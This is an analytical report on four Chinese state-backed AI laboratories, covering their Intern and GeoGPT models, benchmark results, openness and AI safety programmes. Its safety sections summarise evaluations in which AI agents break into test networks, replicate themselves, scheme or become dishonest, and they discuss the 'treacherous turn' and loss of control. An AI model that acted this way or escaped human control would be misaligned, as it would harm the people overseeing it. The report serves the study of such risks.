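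The team argues that a model covering many sciences needs more capacity because each science has its own notation and rare knowledge. As evidence, it compares Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying dataset. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 tasks and the specialised model averaged 39.24, though the specialised model scored higher on four tasks, including non-coding RNA classification (63.09 to 34.50). The team had also improved the training data for its own model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of better data.

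The laboratory's next series weakens the argument for larger models. Intern-S2-Preview, described in August 2026, comes in two versions much smaller than Intern-S1-Pro, with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. InternLM's model card, *Intern-S2-Preview* (the page that accompanies the download), reports that the 35-billion-parameter version matches Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. According to GitCode, only about 3 billion of that version's parameters are active at a time.

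The team built that smaller version on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The larger one almost certainly started from Qwen3.5 too, since its 397 billion parameters exactly match a Qwen3.5 model that the laboratory uses for comparison. The team first did further pre-training, which included images of whole pages from scientific papers. It then trained two expert models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. One was for reasoning and the other for agent work, meaning long tasks with tools and files. A single "student" model then learned from both.

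*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also tests a way to add a specialism without retraining the main model. A separate "memory" model of 4 billion parameters reads the same text, and a small router mixes the two predictions for the next token:

p_final = (1 − λ) × p_main + λ × p_memory

The router sets λ between 0 and 1 for each token, so the memory can have a strong influence in a passage on genetics and little elsewhere. A biology memory raised the average score on one set of 21 biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32, though scores fell on seven of them.

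### What the Intern scores measure

These are some of the laboratory's own results for the larger Intern-S2-Preview, from the same technical report. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Claude Opus 4.8 is from the American company Anthropic.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview (397B) | Qwen3.5 (397B) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (scientific reasoning) | 63.97 | 45.02 | 51.45 | 58.00 |
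| MolecularIQ (molecular structure) | 61.49 | 41.48 | 60.91 | 66.78 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.11 | 46.35 | 51.97 | 56.21 |
| ResearchClawBench (whole research tasks) | 18.44 | 15.86 | 23.35 | 21.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.75 | 87.80 | 87.22 | 90.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.56 | 43.55 | 62.10 | 69.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 67.42 | 51.30 | 77.90 | 84.60 |

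If Qwen3.5 was the starting point, Shanghai's training added roughly the gap between the first two columns, which is 18 points in software engineering and 19 in SciReasoner, but only two in general knowledge. On a test of following complex instructions, which is not in the table, the model scored a point lower than Qwen3.5. The laboratory thus made a real contribution in fairly specific areas, and much of the model's general knowledge probably came from Alibaba.

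The largest leads on scientific tasks need more caution. In predicting crystal structures, the new model scored 67.88 and the best rival 16.75, but the laboratory calls that evaluation set internal. On the biology tasks, it scored 56.92 and no rival reached 14. The laboratory had already trained Intern-S1-Pro on the dataset behind those tasks. Training on tasks and their answer formats can produce a huge lead over a general model that was not trained on them. The advantage is still useful to a biologist with exactly those tasks, but it is weak evidence of better scientific reasoning in general.

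SciReasoner scores can depend heavily on the test conditions. In March 2026 the laboratory reported 55.5 for Intern-S1-Pro and between 11.9 and 15.3 for its four rivals. In August every rival scored at least 45, and GPT-5.5 reached 61.15, reducing the laboratory's lead from 40 points to less than three. The rivals were newer models by then, but they are unlikely to have all become three or four times better at science within months, especially as American models hardly improved on the biology tasks. A change in the prompts, scoring or reasoning settings is a more likely explanation.

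Shanghai AI Laboratory also makes the tools used to produce many of these numbers. Its OpenCompass platform runs language models through large collections of tests under common settings, and companion tools cover images (VLMEvalKit) and agents (AgentCompass). The laboratory used OpenCompass for both Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview, so it built the models, ran the comparison and maintained the testing software. OpenCompass is open source, so outsiders can rerun a test and check the settings, but a developer still chooses which test results to publish.

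Of the four laboratories, Shanghai AI Laboratory has, through OpenCompass, a role in capability testing that does not depend on its own models being the best. A company can use OpenCompass to test a model unrelated to the laboratory's Intern series.

### Zhejiang Lab and Zhongguancun Laboratory

Zhejiang Lab also concentrates on science. In slides from March 2026, it lists a "Science Foundation Model", GeoGPT for the earth sciences and OneAstronomy among its public technical products (Zhejiang Lab, 2026). It presents them as part of its efforts at open scientific cooperation. It has also set up a governance committee for GeoGPT, which is unusual for a model in a single field.

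Zhejiang Lab built GeoGPT on other developers' models. The released versions include one based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and one based on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Zhejiang Lab trained these models further on geoscience literature and added tools for working with papers and data. This is sensible, since geologists would gain little from the laboratory training its own general language model from scratch. Because the base models came from other developers, GeoGPT's size and fluency are poor evidence of Zhejiang Lab's ability to pre-train a model.

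The science foundation model is presumably the one Zhejiang Lab calls 021. It has a broader scope than GeoGPT, which makes it closer to Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1 series. If Zhejiang Lab pre-trained 021 from scratch, that would be a much larger achievement than adapting Llama or Qwen, but the way GeoGPT was built doesn't indicate how 021 was.

Zhongguancun Laboratory publishes mostly on networks and security, and has no model family as well known as Intern or GeoGPT. Security researchers don't need a general chatbot to study other people's models or to train small ones that recognise malicious traffic. A laboratory with a security mission may also keep its models private, so the lack of a well-known model shows little about what Zhongguancun can build.

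### Openness, adoption and distance from the companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory is by far the most open of the four. It publishes weights, long technical reports and testing software. Anyone can download the larger Intern-S2-Preview or use it through the laboratory's online service. Zhejiang Lab has released GeoGPT weights. Peng Cheng has shared models through OpenI, but it has influenced other developers most through the Ascend systems it helped design.

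Releasing models openly has not clearly led to wide use. According to its model card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* had 404 downloads in the month to 22 August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. The count was taken soon after the technical report came out and excludes other download sites and the online service. Few users own hardware that can run so large a model. Even so, 404 is a small number for a laboratory's most capable model.

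In a more favourable sign, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026) names Shanghai AI Laboratory first among the academic institutions that contribute to ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site that Alibaba co-founded. However, the Intern open-source community was one of the report's research partners, and a list of contributors does not measure how many people use their models.

Chinese companies are ahead on most hard practical work. The larger Intern-S2-Preview is almost level with GLM-5.2 in software engineering but about ten points behind it in command-line work. It also trails on whole research tasks, which should be a strength of a scientific model. The gap at the end of 2026 is probably wider, because companies have kept releasing stronger models. Lv (2026) reports in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Alibaba released the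 weights of a Qwen3.8 model on 13 August. Going by its name, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Shanghai AI Laboratory's August comparison still used Qwen3.5.

Size alone is a poor measure of that distance. *SAIL* (2026), an October paper on scientific AI agents, lists eight larger models, all from Chinese companies. On the harder version of an end-to-end research test, a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters scored 86.18, while a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the delivery company Meituan scored 42.85. A state laboratory could therefore compete using a much smaller model if its data and training were good enough, and Intern-S2-Preview appears to be an attempt to do this.

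Of the four laboratories, Shanghai and Zhejiang overlap most clearly. Both adapt open models for science, have used Alibaba's Qwen, and cover astronomy and the earth sciences. Peng Cheng published joint papers with Huawei and Baidu in 2021. Its work is connected to Shanghai's through hardware, as one of Shanghai's Intern models can run on the kind of chip that Peng Cheng helped to establish.

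## AI safety and security work at the four laboratories

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security", so a laboratory with a programme in AI 安全 may be doing any of four different kinds of work.

| Sense of 安全 | The worry | Known work at the four laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI risk | Severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control | Shanghai: a risk framework and model evaluations. Peng Cheng: writings by its director |
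| Content safety | Illegal, offensive or politically forbidden output | Shanghai: test sets and standards |
| Data protection | Leaks or misuse of private data | Peng Cheng: a design for sharing data. Shanghai: standards |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on computers and networks | Peng Cheng: a cyber range. Zhongguancun: network security research |

Some work fits two rows. For example, when Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether a model can break into a server, it is studying a frontier risk that also concerns cybersecurity.

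Chinese rules have mostly dealt with the last three senses. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for AI emergencies that sort incidents into content, data and cyberattacks. The guidelines barely cover frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI. National standards for generative AI, in effect since November 2025, list 31 risks, many of them about content, such as violations of "core socialist values". An early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but the drafters removed the passage, according to the newsletter.

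Frontier risk has since become more prominent in official guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a principle on preventing loss of control. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop faster than humans can foresee or control. Shanghai AI Laboratory had been working on such risks for at least two years by then.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework

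The laboratory's earlier test sets covered both content safety and frontier risk. FLAMES tests in Chinese whether a model respects fairness, safety, morality, data protection and the law, and its definition of morality includes traditional Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. SALAD-Bench covers toxic language and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and it tests methods of attacking and defending models as well as the models themselves. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 report that looked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the 2024 versions of both.

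The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and first published in 2025, covers only severe risks, in four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. A "red line" is an outcome nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model could contribute to one.

The framework's users draw the lines by describing how harm could come about, considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in virus experiments has a worrying capability, but the risk is much lower if only vetted researchers can use it than if anyone can, including someone who wants to build a weapon.

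Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets out what should follow from a model's position:

- **Green zone:** the developer can deploy the model routinely but keeps monitoring it.
- **Yellow zone:** the developer strengthens the safeguards and controls deployment.
- **Red zone:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk sufficiently.

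The framework had reached version 2.0 by November 2026. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

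The companion exists because many of the measures in version 2.0 depend on the developer keeping control of its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access, watch for abuse or withdraw a bad release. Once people have downloaded the weights, none of these measures work, and users can also train the safeguards away. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious warning thresholds for pre-release tests.

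### What the risk evaluations found

For the first evaluation, in July 2025, the laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found that none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
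| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The biological and chemical result is the most troubling, because the laboratory could not establish that most models were below the warning line. It said that a firmer judgement would need detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. The next version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the seven areas but not the biological and chemical one.

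That February 2026 version covered 13 newer models, and its cyber tests show how the laboratory works. An AI agent with standard security tools tried to break into 32 isolated test environments. It had up to five attempts at each and succeeded if it retrieved a hidden piece of text. There were four kinds of environment:

- A: 17 with a single vulnerable computer.
- B: seven with several computers, in most cases including some with no known weakness.
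- C: five in which the agent had to use one compromised computer to reach the next.
- D: three behind an up-to-date commercial-grade firewall.

The overall score is a weighted average of the results:

score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, about 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.590, 0.370, 0.133 and 0.333 on the four parts. Models did much worse when they had to find the vulnerable computer among harmless ones, and none completed the longest chain of attacks. This suggests that tests with a single target known to be vulnerable overstate how dangerous a model would be in practice.

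However, the report's text and its table of scores are inconsistent. The lowest score is 0.075 in the text, but one model has 0.012 in the table. More seriously, Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but three models have 0.333 on that part in the table, which is one success in three. Claude's overall score is correct only if that success counts. Some scores for chained attacks also imply partial credit, although the stated rule is pass or fail. The ranking of the top two models is probably sound, but the claim about firewalls is not reliable. The tests ended in January 2026, and models have improved too much since then for the failures to indicate current limits.

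Other findings concern how unsafe behaviour develops. When 1% to 5% of a model's additional training data was flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Agents that stored their own experiences and built their own tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection.

The laboratory also tested remedies. In one, an attacking agent breaks into a system and reports how it did so, and a defending agent then rewrites the code. The defence succeeds only if the attack fails and the service still works, since an agent could otherwise stop the attack by shutting the service down. Another remedy, training models to resist manipulation, reduced the measured shifts in their opinions by up to 62%.

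Self-replication results depend heavily on the test scenario. In a separate 2025 study, the laboratory put 21 models in charge of a computer service and either sharply increased demand on it or cut its resources. AI Safety in China reports that more than half of the models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication", whereas the July evaluation had placed most models in the green zone. The two results are compatible. An agent that copies itself to handle a rush of users may be pursuing its assigned job too freely, which is a real problem but different from trying to escape.

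### Whether the framework binds the laboratory

It is unclear whether Shanghai AI Laboratory has to apply the framework to its own releases. Neither evaluation included any of its Intern models. The February 2026 evaluation left out Intern-S1-Pro because the laboratory released it four days after testing closed, but earlier Intern models were available.

Some developers have published policies on what they will do if their own models become dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver. Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among them. The list is undated and may be incomplete, but the laboratory's absence fits the impression that the framework is more a guide for the field than a commitment by the laboratory.

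Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes model weights, so if a released Intern model turned out to be in the yellow zone, the laboratory could no longer "control deployment" as the framework requires. To comply, it would have to do the important tests before release. Publishing the results for each model would be the simplest way to show that it had done so.

### The AI-45° Law and SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the "AI-45° Law" in July 2024. It holds that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph with AI performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Short departures from the line are acceptable, but the risk of disaster grows if development stays below it for long. The laboratory's *R²AI* (2025) warns that staying above the line for long may hold back innovation unnecessarily through too much caution.

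This is a principle of balance, not a scientific law. Performance and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how someone scales the axes, and nobody could measure it for a given model. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that Zhou's graph resembles one from METR, but METR recommends keeping safeguards sufficiently ahead of capabilities. In Zhou's version, too much safety is also a problem, which suits a laboratory whose main job is to advance Chinese AI.

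Zhou also described three stages of safety technology. "Approximate alignment" covers present methods, such as training a model on human feedback. "Intervenable" AI would let people examine and change a model's internal workings. "Reflectable" AI, the last stage, involves "value training" and reasoning about causes, but the methods Zhou has in mind are unclear.

SafeWork-R1, a model that works with both text and images, is the laboratory's attempt to apply the 45° principle. The laboratory trained it in stages by reinforcement learning, using a method it calls SafeLadder. Automatic verifiers scored the model's answers against several principles, to reward safe behaviour as well as good reasoning.

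*SafeWork-R1* (2025) also describes three additions for when the model is in use:

- The model can search and reflect on its reasoning before it answers.
- A separate "value model" can steer the answer while the main model is producing it.
- A user can edit the model's written reasoning, and the model continues from the corrected version.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested its own model, SafeWork-R1, and found improvements in both safety and general reasoning. This is evidence against the common view that safety training must make a model less capable. However, results from one model do not show whether safety and capability will continue to improve together as models become much stronger.

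### Shanghai's role in standards

Shanghai AI Laboratory has several formal positions in Chinese standard-setting. Its assistant director, Qiao Yu, was chosen in July 2023 to lead the large-model group of China's national AI standardisation body. In October 2023, Qiao became a vice-chair of an expert committee on AI security and governance at the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body managed by the national internet regulator. The laboratory leads the association's working group on safety evaluation, whose members include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

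Judging by their titles, the documents from this work mainly concern evaluation procedures, models that handle images, and personal information. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the guide to evaluating such models. The laboratory may therefore have more official influence in content safety and data protection than in frontier risk.

There are exceptions. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, explained version 2.0 of TC260's governance framework on the regulator's website when it was issued. According to China Daily, Wang wrote that the aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping AI under human control. Regulators evidently consider the laboratory suited to explaining the framework, though the commentary does not prove that Wang helped write it.

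It also provides services to industry. Xinhua Silk Road's *“AI-45° Law” balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) reports that nearly 100 large models had gone through the laboratory's security testing platform and that it had trained more than 200 companies in Shanghai. The article is a state-media feature and gives no test results, so the figures show the scale of the service but not how demanding the tests were.

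### Peng Cheng's data-protection design

Peng Cheng Laboratory's best-documented work on 安全 (safety and security) comes from its computing and network projects. Anyone who shares a computer as large as Cloud Brain has to decide who may see the data on it. A hospital or city government, for example, may want researchers to learn from its records without handing over the records themselves.

Gao, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, proposes moving the program to the data instead of moving the data to the programmer. The system works as follows:

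1. The owner classifies the data by sensitivity and places it on the protected platform.
2. An outside researcher receives a sample or artificial substitute data, and uses it to write and debug a program.
3. The program enters a sealed area and runs on the complete data, which the researcher cannot open.
4. Reviewers check the result, and only general information, such as a trained model's parameters, may leave.

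In an extended version, the data owner decides remotely who may run programs on the data, so the owner can sell use of the data without giving up ownership. Gao also suggests a "data trust", in which several cities would store government data on Cloud Brain under these rules. The slides list health, transport, finance and the police as possible sources.

The last step is the hardest to secure because a trained model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone may be able to recover private records from parameters that look harmless. The design includes an audit to stop users from smuggling data out in their results, but the slides don't explain how reviewers would detect memorised records. The slides describe an architecture but are not evidence that cities have adopted it.

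### The cyber range

The sealed area in this design uses technology from Peng Cheng's cyber range, a simulated network where people practise attacking and defending computer systems. MERICS considers the range one of the most sophisticated in China and argues that it may serve offensive as well as defensive purposes. Wider concern about the laboratory's possible military uses also led the US to add it to the Entity List.

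MERICS reports that the People's Liberation Army is believed to practise offensive operations on the range. Its main supporting evidence concerns Fang Binxing, who was behind the range's creation and is known as the father of the "Great Firewall", China's internet censorship system. Fang has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective. MERICS thinks this makes it more credible that the laboratory's work is not purely defensive.

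*Chinese AISI Counterparts* also reports a formal collaboration between Peng Cheng and the army's National University of Defense Technology. It says some of Peng Cheng's work is likely to be for cyber offence, relying on a 2022 survey of Chinese cyber ranges by Dakota Cary of Georgetown University.

The evidence makes offensive training plausible but is indirect. Fang's opinions show what one influential founder wanted, but they do not show which exercises take place. Defenders also need to practise against realistic attacks, so a range with attacking teams is normal even for purely defensive training. Links with the military university vary in significance. For example, Gao's slides list it among nine universities that hosted campus events for Peng Cheng's open-source community. A record of a military exercise on the range would be much stronger evidence, but neither MERICS nor *Chinese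 AISI Counterparts* describes one.

The range could also be useful for AI safety, because an institution with realistic simulated networks is well placed to test what AI models can do in an attack. The laboratory's military links make foreign safety institutes less likely to work with it, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* advises them to consider carefully whether they should.

### Peng Cheng and frontier risk

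Peng Cheng's director, Gao, has written about loss of control for years. In 2021 he co-wrote one of the most detailed Chinese-language papers on how very capable AI might escape human control. The paper discusses how hard it is to give an AI system the right goal. For instance, an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The paper also discusses the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer switch it off. Its proposed remedies include AI whose workings people can understand, technical standards and international cooperation.

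Gao later co-wrote a widely cited survey of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and published advice in a Communist Party newspaper on keeping humans in control of AI. Gao also spoke to the Politburo about AI in 2018. These activities bring Peng Cheng into the debate at a high level, but they are mostly one person's work, not a laboratory programme.

Other Peng Cheng researchers published papers in 2023 and 2024 on watermarks that identify a model, aligning models to people with different preferences, and measuring models' cultural leanings. These look like scattered collaborations, because the topics have little in common and there is no shared set of tests like Shanghai's. In governance, MERICS calls the laboratory an important voice on brain-computer interfaces, and Peng Cheng scientists help set technical standards.

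### Zhejiang Lab and Zhongguancun Laboratory

Zhongguancun Laboratory's known research is mainly in cybersecurity. Protecting internet routes or detecting malicious traffic is 安全 work in the ordinary Chinese sense, and may use AI as a tool. This research does not show whether the laboratory also studies dangerous abilities in AI models.

Zhejiang Lab has a governance committee that oversees GeoGPT, but this differs from testing general models for severe risks. Zhejiang University, which helped found the laboratory, has published papers on safer protein-design models and on how attacks defeat a model's safeguards. The newsletter that describes these papers credits them to the university, so they should not count as the laboratory's work.

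*Chinese AISI Counterparts* covers three state-backed research institutions in detail: Peng Cheng, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhejiang Lab and Zhongguancun are not among them, which suggests that neither was prominent in frontier safety by October 2024 but is weak evidence about their work since then.
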